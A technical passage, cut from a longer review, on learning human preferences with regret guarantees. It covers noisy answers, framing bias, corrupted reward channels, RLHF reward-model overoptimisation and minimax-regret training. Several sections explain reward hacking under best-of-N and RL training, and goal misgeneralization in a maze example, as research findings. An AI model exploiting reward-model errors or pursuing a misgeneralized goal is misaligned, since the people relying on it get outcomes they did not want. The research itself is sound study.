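where σ is the typical error in how people perceive an option's value, p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough, and erf⁻¹ is a standard function from statistics. For ten questions and a probability of 90%, the budget is about 5.7σ. The formula lets positive and negative errors cancel out, although slack can't be negative. This makes little difference over ten questions, but a hundred questions about closely matched options could easily need more slack than the formula provides.

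*Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (Bertsimas and O'Hair, 2013) limits the number of wrong answers instead of their size. If at most one answer can be wrong, the system needs two answers of "A" to be sure that A is better, so it needs two or three answers where one would have been enough. The certificate is again 0 and now covers errors of any size. With a 10% error rate, however, there is still a 2.8% chance that two or more of three answers are wrong. Vayanos and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it guards against large errors that are unlikely.

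A system can also use a confidence set, which leaves out the least plausible values of w and keeps enough of the rest to reach a chosen probability. With a 10% error rate, one "A" makes it 93.75% likely that w is at least 0.375, so the system can certify a regret of 0 with that probability. To be 95% sure, it has to extend the set down to w = 0.3, which raises the bound to 1.2. To be 99% sure, it has to go down to 0.06, and the bound becomes 5.04, not much better than the 6 it had before asking. These probabilities are only as good as the assumed prior and error rate. (ALEC's bound was too optimistic when the system underestimated people's errors.)

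The fourth repair comes from possibility theory, which gives each w a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. In the method of Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, every answer comes with a level of confidence, which either the person or the analyst supplies. If the person picks A with a confidence of 0.7, every w from 0.375 up remains fully possible, and every lower w keeps a possibility of 0.3. The system then averages A's max regret over the two levels:

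0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

If the answer is at least 70% likely to be right, A's expected loss is at most 1.8. If every answer has a confidence of 1, the method is ordinary minimax regret. Lower confidence never reduces the calculated regret, so after the same questions and answers, the system is never closer to its tolerance than one using ordinary minimax regret.

An earlier paper, *Preference Elicitation with Uncertainty* (Guillot and Destercke, 2019), uses belief functions, which attach weights to whole sets of values. In the example, this method would give a weight of 0.7 to the values from 0.375 up and 0.3 to the full range. It gives the same results as possibility theory after one answer, but the number of sets can grow quickly as answers accumulate. In possibility theory the sets always fit inside one another, which keeps the calculation smaller.

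| Method | What it assumes | Bound on A's loss after one "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feasible set | no wrong answers | 0 |
| Slack of 2 | people err only if the plans differ by 2 or less | 2 |
| At most one wrong answer | the limit is right | 6, then 0 after a second "A" |
| 95% confidence set | uniform prior, 10% error rate | 1.2, with 95% probability |
| Possibility theory, confidence 0.7 | the answer is at least 70% likely to be right | 1.8 on average |

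The possibility method can detect contradictions between answers. If the person in the example later picks B, also with a confidence of 0.7, no w has a possibility above 0.3. The gap between 0.3 and 1 measures how inconsistent the answers are. A posterior doesn't show this inconsistency because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after every answer. A Bayesian system can still check how improbable the answers were under every w, but this takes a separate step.

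Adam and Destercke tested the method on 200 simulated users who chose among 30 options with values between 0 and 1. The users gave their true preference 70% of the time and answered at random otherwise, so about 15% of answers were wrong. Ordinary minimax regret led to an average true loss of 0.105. The possibility method reduced this to 0.044 with a confidence of 0.7, and to 0.081 with a confidence of 0.9, which overstated the users' reliability. Part of the improvement came from stopping at the first contradiction, sometimes after only three questions. Underestimating reliability did no harm, as the loss at a confidence of 0.5 was 0.043.

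When answers contradict each other, one option is to keep a maximal coherent subset, a group of answers that can all be true together and that no other answer can join without a contradiction. Finding every such group is NP-hard, according to Adam and Destercke (2022). In *Handling Inconsistent Preferences Using Possibilities and Information Fusion* (Adam and Destercke, 2023), keeping the coherent group with the most confident answers led to an average loss of 0.046, compared with 0.130 for a method that assumes only that a certain number of answers are right. The best possible group would have reduced the loss to 0.007, but a system can't identify that group without knowing the person's true preferences. Any certificate the system calculates after discarding answers depends on having discarded the right ones.

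### When the mistakes are systematic

These repairs work best if mistakes are occasional and unrelated. Suppose instead that someone has w = 0.2, so plan B is better by 2.8, but the question makes speed so prominent that they answer as if w were 0.5 and pick A every time. A system that assumes a 10% error rate multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine after each answer. After five answers, it calculates about a 1 in 100,000 chance that B is better and an expected loss of 0.00003, although the true loss is still 2.8. The minimax regret system certified a loss of 0 after the first answer.

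More detailed questions wouldn't help. If the system asked whether w was above 0.3, above 0.4 and so on, the posterior and the feasible set would both narrow towards 0.5. Repeating a question corrects random errors as long as people choose the better option more than half the time. If they choose the worse option more often, repetition makes the system more certain of the wrong answer.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites research in which question order changed how people described their values, and an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

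Fatigue causes a different problem. If a tired person answers at random, a system that still assumes a 10% error rate will treat the answers as informative. Suppose someone answers "A or B?" ten times by tossing a coin. There is a 75% chance that one plan gets at least two more votes than the other, in which case the system multiplies the odds in favour of that plan by at least 81. A model in which the error rate rises with the number of questions would avoid this, but someone has to know how fast it rises.

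The system may also assume the wrong rule for how people combine features. Suppose someone judges each plan by its weaker feature, and so values A at 2, B at 0 and C at 3.5. C is their best plan, but no w makes it best in the weighted-sum model. When asked "A or B?", they truthfully answer "A". The system then certifies a regret of 0 and takes A, which is worth 1.5 less to them than C. If asked to compare C with A and with B, they would choose C both times. No w fits both answers, because C beats A only if w is below 0.19 and beats B only if w is above 0.56. Those answers would expose the wrong model, but the system stops asking once it has certified a regret of 0.

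Adam and Destercke's simulations suggest that a possibility-based system can often detect that it has assumed the wrong rule, especially if the true rule is very different. In one test, switching to the right rule after detection cut the average loss from 0.103 to 0.006. In another, where the right rule had many more parameters, the loss fell only from 0.095 to 0.068. When the wrong rule went undetected, the loss was small in both tests (0.024 and 0.009), presumably because the two rules usually led to similar choices. These results are reassuring about wrong rules but not about framing, which can produce answers that are consistent but wrong. Adam and Destercke also say it is difficult to tell whether the user or the model is mistaken.

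Leaving out a feature can mislead the system even if every answer is truthful. Say plan A shares the person's data with another company, which reduces its value to them by 5. Someone with w = 0.6 would otherwise prefer A by 3.6 but now picks B. A system that models only speed and care concludes that w is below 0.375. Taking B is right in this case, but the system's estimate of w is wrong. If it later finds a version of A that doesn't share data, it will still take B, and the person loses 3.6. If the question never mentions data sharing, the person picks A and the system doesn't learn about the problem.

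### Recent evidence from reward learning

Many reward models for language models are trained by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to comparisons from many people, as if everyone had the same reward function. Widespread agreement can then look like strong preference. If 99% of people slightly prefer one answer and each of them says so reliably, the fitted model gives that answer a much higher reward.

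*The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a different way to fit the model that allows for differences between people. In tests on simulated people calibrated to real users, it reduced the angle between the learned and true weights from 63 degrees with the standard method to 41 degrees. The share of comparisons on which the model disagreed with the population fell from 12% to 8%. Even a large error in the weights therefore affected a fairly small share of comparisons, much as Wilde and colleagues found for driving paths. But these figures don't measure how much value is at stake in the remaining 8%, and a system that searches for the highest score may select the cases where the model is wrong.

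Comparisons can also fail to capture what a single person wants. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who have several priorities for how an automated system should decide. Some priorities concern all of its decisions together. For example, a manager may want the system to use plans A and B equally often so that neither of two teams gets all the work. Whether the manager prefers A today depends on what the system does on other days, which the question "A or B?" leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single decisions can't identify some priorities of this kind, even if the system knows in advance that they might exist.

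A person's priorities can also conflict within a single decision. In one example, a person must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers. Someone who can't settle the conflict but has to answer may choose at random or fall back on a simple rule, and a Bradley-Terry model treats the answer as a noisy preference. In simulations, the resulting errors were large on some measures and modest on others. Letting people say they were undecided avoided the forced answer and could considerably reduce the number of questions. An undecided answer is also useful to a satisficing system, since someone who can't choose between two options may be willing to accept either.

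### Correcting for a known bias

If researchers know which systematic errors people make, they can design questions that avoid them. Hines and Larson did this in 2010 for the way people treat probabilities. Mehr's *Minimax Regret Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* summarises their work.

Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory can't account for both preferences. If $4,000 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $3,000 is above 0.8, and the second implies that it is below 0.8. In cumulative prospect theory, people make such choices because the weight they give a probability can differ from the probability itself.

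People who misjudge probabilities can give misleading answers to the gambles that Wang and Boutilier used to find utilities. Suppose someone treats an 80% chance of the best outcome as if it were 60%. They will be indifferent between that gamble and an outcome with a utility of 0.6, but the system will conclude that the outcome is worth 0.8. Further questions narrow the range around 0.8, so the bound on regret shrinks while the error of 0.2 remains. Hines and Larson simulated a user like this and ran ordinary minimax regret until the bound was at most 0.01. According to Mehr, the true regret was often high.

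Their solution has two steps. Let g(p) be the weight that a person gives to probability p. The system first asks questions to find a probability p* for which g(p*) is half of g(1 − p*). For someone who doesn't distort probabilities, p* is one third. Then it takes two outcomes whose utilities it already knows, a worse one s and a better one t, and asks the person to name an outcome v that makes these gambles equally good:

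- t with probability p*, otherwise s
- v with probability 1 − p*, otherwise s.

Under the theory, this means that

g(p*) × (u(t) − u(s)) = g(1 − p*) × (u(v) − u(s)),

where u is the person's utility. Since g(p*) is half of g(1 − p*), the utility of v must be exactly halfway between those of s and t. The system can then update its constraints and calculate minimax regret as usual, without knowing the rest of g.

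The method replaces the assumption that people treat probabilities correctly with the weaker assumption that they follow prospect theory, but its questions are harder to answer. Ten questions were enough to find p* in the simulations, but the person must then invent an outcome that makes two gambles equally attractive. Mehr doubts that many people could do this, especially if the outcomes don't lie on a simple scale such as money, and notes that Hines and Larson didn't test the method in a real setting.

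### When nothing connects behaviour to reward

Hines and Larson could correct for a bias because they had a theory of it. Without any assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want, no method can guarantee much. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for agents whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's maximum regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

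The proof compares two worlds that look the same to the agent. In the first, each state has a true reward r between 0 and 1. In the second, its true reward is 1 − r, but the corruption is also reversed, so the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the second.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first world. The best possible total in the second is then t − m, and the agent's two regrets add up to

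(M − G) + ((t − m) − (t − G)) = M − m.

At least one of the two regrets must be (M − m)/2 or more. The worst policy in the first world has regret M − m, and the result follows from choosing the world where this difference is largest.

Suppose someone choosing among the three plans either has w = 1 and picks the better plan, or has the opposite values (0 for A, 10 for B and 6.5 for C) and always picks the worse one. They answer "A" either way. Taking either A or B could lose 10. Tossing a coin between A and B loses 5 on average in both cases, and no rule can guarantee less. A system that ignores every answer can therefore do as well in the worst case as one that uses them, however many questions it asks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves a similar result for regret as a share of the attainable value when the feasible set contains enough different reward functions.

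It seems natural to reply that people who always choose what they like least are too strange to take seriously. Researchers often exclude strange explanations by preferring simple ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even if the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, many pairs of p and R fit equally well. Three of them are very simple:

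- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and wants to avoid everything they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program for any pair that fits the person's behaviour must also generate that behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs above, so those three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A realistic pair needs more detail, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. A simplicity prior would therefore tend to favour the three unrealistic pairs.

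A preference for simpler explanations also can't separate a realistic pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program's length and leaves behaviour unchanged. This argument is stronger than the claim that realistic pairs are more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but don't prove. Both assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any pair could have the shortest program.

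Learning preferences may still be possible. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the weakest ones that are sufficient for learning preferences.

For a question like "A or B?", a system can use the majority of repeated answers if it assumes that people pick the better plan more than half the time and that their errors are independent. The less accurate it assumes people are, the more answers it needs. If people are right 90% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, it takes about 65 answers to bring the error rate below 5%. Since one person won't give 65 independent answers to the same question, the system would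 in practice need a stronger assumption or other kinds of evidence.

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state either from a source it knows to be reliable or from more than 2q sources, of which at most q are corrupt. The second condition ensures that a majority of the sources are right. For example, if at most one of a person's comparisons, written instructions and past choices is misleading, the agent can trust whatever at least two of them agree on. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this condition suits faulty sensors better than human biases. A person who underestimates a risk may do so in their comparisons, instructions and choices.

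Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't prevent high regret if the agent can learn about each state only by visiting it. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises expected true reward still has almost the largest possible regret. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best under its prior. In another world that produces the same observations, that state is one of the two corrupt ones and has the lowest true reward. With 100 risky states, the agent can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. Minimising expected loss doesn't limit the worst case, and the agent would calculate a low expected loss if its prior made such a world unlikely.

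The three rules fail in different ways if a system has no grounds to assume that people usually pick the better plan. A minimax regret system that doesn't make this assumption can't rule out any w, so its bound for plan A stays at 6 after every answer, and it never stops asking if its tolerance is below 6. If it assumes error-free answers anyway, it stops after one question with a certificate that may be false.

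An expected-loss system that treats right and wrong answers as equally likely learns nothing from "A or B?", so it takes plan A at once. Its expected loss of 1.125 depends entirely on its prior. The expected-loss rule doesn't get stuck, but a system that uses it and wrongly assumes people are reliable becomes more confident with every answer, as in the framing example.

A satisficing system with an aspiration level of 3 takes plan C without asking, so a wrong answer can't mislead it. With a level of 5 it has to ask, and a mistaken answer can leave the person with a plan worth only 2 or 0. Everitt and colleagues find that a quantilizer, which picks at random among high-scoring options, can also help if few of the scores are corrupt. But if the reward function leaves out something that all of those options harm, choosing among them at random gives no protection.

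## Whether a stopping guarantee carries over to new options and large reward models

Suppose the person correctly answers "A" to "A or B?" The answer implies that w is at least 0.375, so the system calculates that plan A has a max regret of 0 and stops asking. Then plan D (speed 0, care 12) becomes available. The certificate no longer holds, even though the answer is still correct, because D is worth 12 − 12w, which is more than A whenever w is below 0.5. At w = 0.375, D is worth 7.5 and A is worth 5, so A's max regret has risen from 0 to 2.5. A system with a tolerance of 2 has to ask another question.

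A certificate can also fail because an option disappears. If someone withdraws plan A after the same answer, plan C has the lowest max regret of the remaining plans, at 1.5.

A system using minimax regret asks fewer questions because it ignores differences in w that can't affect the current choice, but new options can make those differences matter. Expected loss has the same weakness in a milder form. With a uniform prior, adding D raises A's expected loss from 0 to 0.25. A satisficing system with an aspiration level of 5 can keep plan A, which is still worth at least 5.

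The answer is still useful, because a system that has stored the feasible set or the posterior can recalculate when the available options change. Here, asking "A or D?" would settle the matter, but only if the person is still there to answer.

### Learning the weights instead of the choice

The alternative is to keep asking until the system knows w itself. Suppose its estimate is ŵ and plan a looks at least as good as plan b under that estimate. The value of a plan is care + w × (speed − care), so if b is in fact better, the loss from taking a is at most

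|w − ŵ| × |(speed − care of b) − (speed − care of a)|.

If speed and care always lie between 0 and 12, the second factor is at most 24. An estimate within 0.05 of the true w then limits the loss to 1.2 for any plan in that range, including plans nobody has thought of yet. Estimating w this accurately takes four questions that each halve the remaining range, while choosing among the original three plans took one question.

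*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, by Itai Zilberstein and colleagues, applies this approach to a public policy. The researchers wanted weights that would stay useful as donors, patients and the available policies change. For lungs, the US transplant system asked people which patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, should matter more for priority. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends. Someone may want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing how much priority a blood type should get to achieve that.

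They therefore showed people two sets of results for the whole country and asked which was better, allowing "too close to call" as a third answer. This also avoids part of the problem Flanigan and Si found with comparing single cases, because the options directly include fairness between groups of patients.

The system modeled a person's value for a policy as a weighted sum of six objectives, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its target was an error of at most 0.05 in the weights, measured as the distance between the true and estimated weight vectors when both have length 1. A distance of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about three degrees between the vectors.

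For up to 30 questions, the system used cutting planes, with each question splitting the feasible set through a central point. If the set was still too large, the system switched to sieving. It built a fine grid of millions of candidate profiles and removed those that the earlier answers had ruled out. It then asked the person to rank a random sample through comparisons, used that ranking to eliminate more candidates without asking about them, and repeated the process. Each profile also served as a guess at the weights, because the profile a person likes best on this grid has the same proportions as their weights.

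### What forty questions achieved

In simulations with six objectives, the combined method needed fewer questions than cutting planes, sieving or minimax regret alone. Cutting planes took up to about 50 questions, sieving took more than 100 at high accuracy, and random questions had not reached the target after 250. But Zilberstein and colleagues had adapted minimax regret to recover the whole set of weights, so the comparison shows that it is slower at that task and doesn't show that it needs more questions to choose a policy.

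The combined method needed slightly more questions than a 2024 method based on binary search, but its error in the weights was 30% lower when the researchers added random errors to the simulated people's judgments. With the largest errors they tried, up to 0.1 on a scale where the best possible profile is worth 1, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35, which is still seven times the target.

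In the study with real people, 26 participants finished, after an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). Another 22 gave up, after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. So nearly half of those who started found the questionnaire too long or lost interest, which is a serious drawback of seeking weights that carry over to other decisions. The people who finished came from academic communities, and more than half had doctorates, so their average weights may not match those of patients or the public.

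Each participant then answered ten random test questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers correctly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. If we don't count mistakes where the predicted difference was at most 0.1, accuracy was 91.2%, which suggests that most errors were on close decisions. Language models that read the participants' earlier answers and written explanations did no better: for the 13 people who had given explanations, the best language-model method was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the learned weights.

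The researchers averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the result, using US records from January to March 2019. In a simulation of April to December, they compared it with the current system and a simple policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

| Objective | Average weight | Present system | Most life years | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
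| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
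| Average miles a heart travels | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Overall value | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

An optimiser that knew every future donor and patient would have reached 0.466. The optimised policy achieved 95% of that, and the present system achieved 66%. The simple policy, which doesn't require anyone to answer questions, achieved 92%, or about nine tenths of the optimised policy's improvement over the present system.

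The table also shows that a decision-specific rule could have saved many questions. The optimised policy beats the present system on everything except distance, so the choice between them depends only on whether shorter journeys outweigh the other five objectives together. One question might settle that. The 40 questions are worth asking if the weights will guide many later decisions, or if the choice is between policies as close as those in the last two columns.

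### Why a small regret bound does not transfer

In an appendix, Zilberstein and colleagues explain why they didn't simply stop at a low max regret. A bound for one set of policies generally says little about another, whereas accurate weights are useful for any set. Minimax regret can produce accurate weights if the system calculates regret over every possible profile of length 1. The max regret of an estimate is then exactly

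½ × (largest possible error in the weights)².

Reducing the error in the weights to 0.05 requires max regret to fall to 0.00125, on a scale where the best profile is worth 1. A regret tolerance that sounds strict can therefore leave the weights quite inaccurate.

Suppose the system estimates that two objectives matter equally, with weights of 0.71 each, when the true weights are 0.45 and 0.89. If every mixture of the two objectives is available, the system picks an even one. This is worth 0.95 to the person and the best mixture is worth 1, so the regret is only 0.05. Now suppose a later decision offers only two options, all of the first objective or all of the second. The system rates them equally and may take the first, which is worth 0.45 when the second is worth 0.89, so the same estimate can lead to a regret of 0.44.

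### Bounds before and after questioning

Minimax regret and cutting planes both bound the remaining error only after the questions are answered, which Zilberstein and colleagues call an *ex post* guarantee. An *ex ante* guarantee limits the number of questions beforehand, which helps anyone planning a survey or telling participants how long it will take. Sieving has an *ex ante* guarantee, and the combined method inherits it.

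No method can make the number very small. Each question has three possible answers, so Q questions can distinguish at most 3^Q cases. With d objectives, there are roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights that differ by more than ε, so the system needs about

Q ≥ (d − 1) × log₃(1/ε)

questions in the worst case. For six objectives and an error of 0.05 that is about 14, if we ignore constants. Without the assumption of a weighted sum, the number can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

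The guarantee for sieving is an upper limit on the expected number of questions, and grows in proportion to

d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε)).

If we again ignore constants, this limit is over 900 for the transplant study, where people needed about 40. The limit proves that the questioning will end, but it would be useless for planning a survey. The simulations were a better guide because they gave about the right number.

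Both limits also assume error-free answers. For real participants, the researchers used a version of sieving that allows for small errors, and they acknowledge that the limit on the number of questions doesn't automatically apply to it. The target of 0.05 is also weaker, because with their settings, answers wrong by 0.01 could lead the system to discard a profile 0.04 better than the one it keeps. By the formula above, a loss of 0.04 corresponds to an error in the weights of up to 0.28.

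An *ex post* bound has a practical advantage when people drop out, because the answers they gave still define a feasible set. If someone quits after eight questions, a minimax regret system could use those answers to calculate which action is safest and how much it might lose, and that might be enough for some decisions.

### Reward models that are accurate on average

Six weights are few enough for exact calculations. The reward models used to train language models are much larger: they are neural networks, often with billions of parameters, fitted to large collections of comparisons. Each answer still makes some reward functions less plausible, but it no longer cuts a polytope along a flat plane, and no known method can search all the remaining reward functions for the worst case. The search would also have to cover every response a language model could write.

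Developers usually check a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons that weren't in its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, asks what accurate prediction guarantees once a system starts to optimise the learned reward. A small example shows that it may guarantee very little.

Suppose a language model has 1,000 possible responses to a prompt, all equally likely, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the worst one, whose true reward is 0, a score of 1.01. Its average error is about 0.001, and it ranks 99.8% of all pairs correctly. Yet a system that picks the highest-scoring response will choose the worst one every time, with a regret of 1, the largest possible.

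Weaker optimisation does less harm. In a common method called best-of-N, the system draws N responses at random and returns the one with the highest score.

| Responses drawn | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.37 |

The score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at around 30 draws and then falls. Wang and colleagues, whose regret method for training language models was described earlier, report the same pattern in a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues. As training moved a model further from its starting point, its score from the learned reward model kept improving, but its score from a stronger "gold" reward model rose and then fell.

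We can make the connection between average error and regret exact. Let e be the reward model's average error on responses from the original language model. If a new policy makes no response more than k times as likely as before, its average score differs from its average true reward by at most k × e. Now compare the policy that has the highest score with the one that has the highest true reward, among all policies that respect this limit. Each could be misjudged by k × e, so

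regret ≤ 2 × k × e.

The quantilizer from the section on satisficing has a k of 1/q. With q = 0.1, k is 10, and the quantilizer's regret in the example is at most about 0.02 compared with the best policy under the same limit. A policy that always gives one response has a k of 1,000, so the bound is about 2. That guarantees nothing, because regret can't exceed 1 when rewards run from 0 to 1.

Ordinary training allows a very large k. If developers penalise departures from the original model with strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score/β) and rescales the results. With β = 0.1, overestimating a response's score by 1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore argues that ordinary prediction error is the wrong measure of a reward model. The paper instead weights errors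 by how much the optimised policy will rely on them, and converts the result into a bound on regret.

Another remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during training and gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new human answers. However, reweighting can't help with kinds of response that the comparisons don't include.

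A reward model can also work for one policy and fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on reward models that had been good enough for the agents trained alongside them. This could fail in small tabular problems and in simulated movement tasks. It is the same problem as plan D on a larger scale, because the comparisons had covered the old agent's behaviour and the new agent found behaviour they had never tested.

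### Substitutes for the worst case

Nobody can search all plausible neural reward functions, so researchers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that reward models with identical configurations gave inconsistent results on public datasets, so relying on a single model hides uncertainty.

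Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback), show that several popular ways to combine an ensemble are versions of one formula:

effective score = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r is the score from each model. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to 0 gives the lowest score in the ensemble. In between, the formula is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

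For example, suppose four models give a response a score of 2 and a fifth gives it −3, while all five give another response 0.5. The first response averages 1, so a system that uses averages picks it. With β = 10, its effective score is 0.78 and the system still picks it. With β = 1, its effective score is −1.42, and the system picks the response that all the models agree on.

Averaging the ensemble's scores corresponds to minimising expected loss if we treat the ensemble as a posterior, and taking the lowest score corresponds to maximin. None of these versions is minimax regret, because none compares a response with the alternatives.

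The difference affects how a system spreads its risks. In the earlier example of two responses with scores of 1 and 0.9, minimax regret gave the second one a quarter of the time when the total error could be up to 0.2. If the error can be as large as δ, this probability is

½ × (1 − 0.1/δ),

or zero if δ is 0.1 or less. It rises to 45% for δ = 1. Maximin switches to an even split as soon as δ exceeds 0.1, and so ignores which response has the higher score. At δ = 0.2, the even split has a max regret of 0.15, twice that of the minimax regret policy. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason why maximin did so badly in their experiments. Its highest score was below even the 1.20 of standard training with no protection against errors in the reward model.

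An ensemble is also a poor substitute for a feasible set when a system needs a guarantee. Five models are only five of the reward functions that fit the data, so the true max regret may be higher than the largest regret among them. Models trained on the same comparisons can also share the same errors, so their predictions can match and still be wrong.

Other methods estimate the uncertainty of each score and subtract a multiple of it:

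pessimistic score = score − λ × uncertainty.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-N by penalising responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. In the example with 1,000 responses, a penalty of only 0.02 on the misjudged response would prevent the harm if the uncertainty estimate singled that response out, but such an estimate is hard to find.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-back examples and sets error margins wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. Training then relies less on uncertain scores. On three datasets, this reduced reward hacking and produced better responses than GRPO, the standard method. However, conformal margins are reliable on average for examples like the held-back ones, and optimisation moves a policy towards different examples.

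*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tested the common assumption that a model kept closer to its starting point during training on fixed data will be safer when it later learns from its own responses. Using three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each, it found that more conservative early training could increase reward hacking afterwards, because of responses unlike the training data. A penalty that works on fixed data therefore doesn't guarantee safety once the model starts producing new data.

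### When to stop collecting comparisons

The methods above change how a system uses a reward model, but people still have to decide how many comparisons to collect. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a stopping rule for a fixed pool of response pairs, assuming that the preference between two responses depends on a weighted sum of known features. Their method stops after a finite number of questions and, with a chosen probability such as 95%, correctly predicts the preferred response for every pair in the pool.

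The method keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair. If the whole interval is above zero, the better response is already clear and the system doesn't need to ask about that pair, however wide the interval is. If a narrower interval includes zero, the system needs to ask more about that pair. Methods that reduce the widest interval would therefore ask about the wrong pair. On real preference data, the method produced more accurate reward models than earlier methods for the same number of labels, and better best-of-N results.

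Zhao and Jun object to regret as a target because it measures only whether the system finds the best response. A reward model that correctly ranks a₁ first has zero regret even if it doesn't distinguish a₂ from a₃. The system has good reason to learn more about a₂ and a₃ if a₁ may later be unavailable, as when someone withdraws plan A.

But to get every pair right, the system needs about four times as many questions when the difference in reward within a pair is half as large. If the difference is zero, the system never stops asking, so Zhao and Jun have to assume that no exact ties exist. The method therefore asks most of its questions about the pairs where a mistake does the least harm, which is also Adusumilli's complaint about medical experiments. A compromise would be to stop asking about a pair once the difference is certain to be below a tolerance.

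A stopping rule could also use the confidence sets from *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With high probability, every set the system calculates as answers arrive contains the true weights, so the system can check after each answer and stop at any point without weakening the guarantee. It could, for instance, stop once max regret over the current set falls below a tolerance. But the squared radius of the set includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a set that is tight for six objectives may be far too wide for a model with thousands of features.

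*OPRIDE* (2026) uses a confidence set to choose comparisons. It keeps the policies that could still be best, finds the two whose difference in value is most uncertain, and asks a person to compare an example of each. This directs questions to differences that could affect the decision, much as Regan and Boutilier did in small problems.

The guarantees closest to practice thus cover a fixed pool of pairs or, in Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, a fixed list of alternatives. A language model trained on the result will write responses outside that pool or list, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

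### Minimax regret over training situations

Researchers have also used minimax regret to train agents whose reward function is already written down. An agent can receive correct rewards and still learn the wrong goal if the right and wrong goals nearly always lead to the same behaviour in training. This is called goal misgeneralization. For example, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, but the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese anywhere else.

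*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a maze "distinguishing" if the two goals lead to different behaviour there. Suppose a share α of the training mazes are distinguishing and total reward runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the other mazes and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss is at most α. If training finds only a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it may produce this mouse. If 90% of the mazes after training are distinguishing and the mouse loses at least 0.5 in each, its average loss is at least 0.45.

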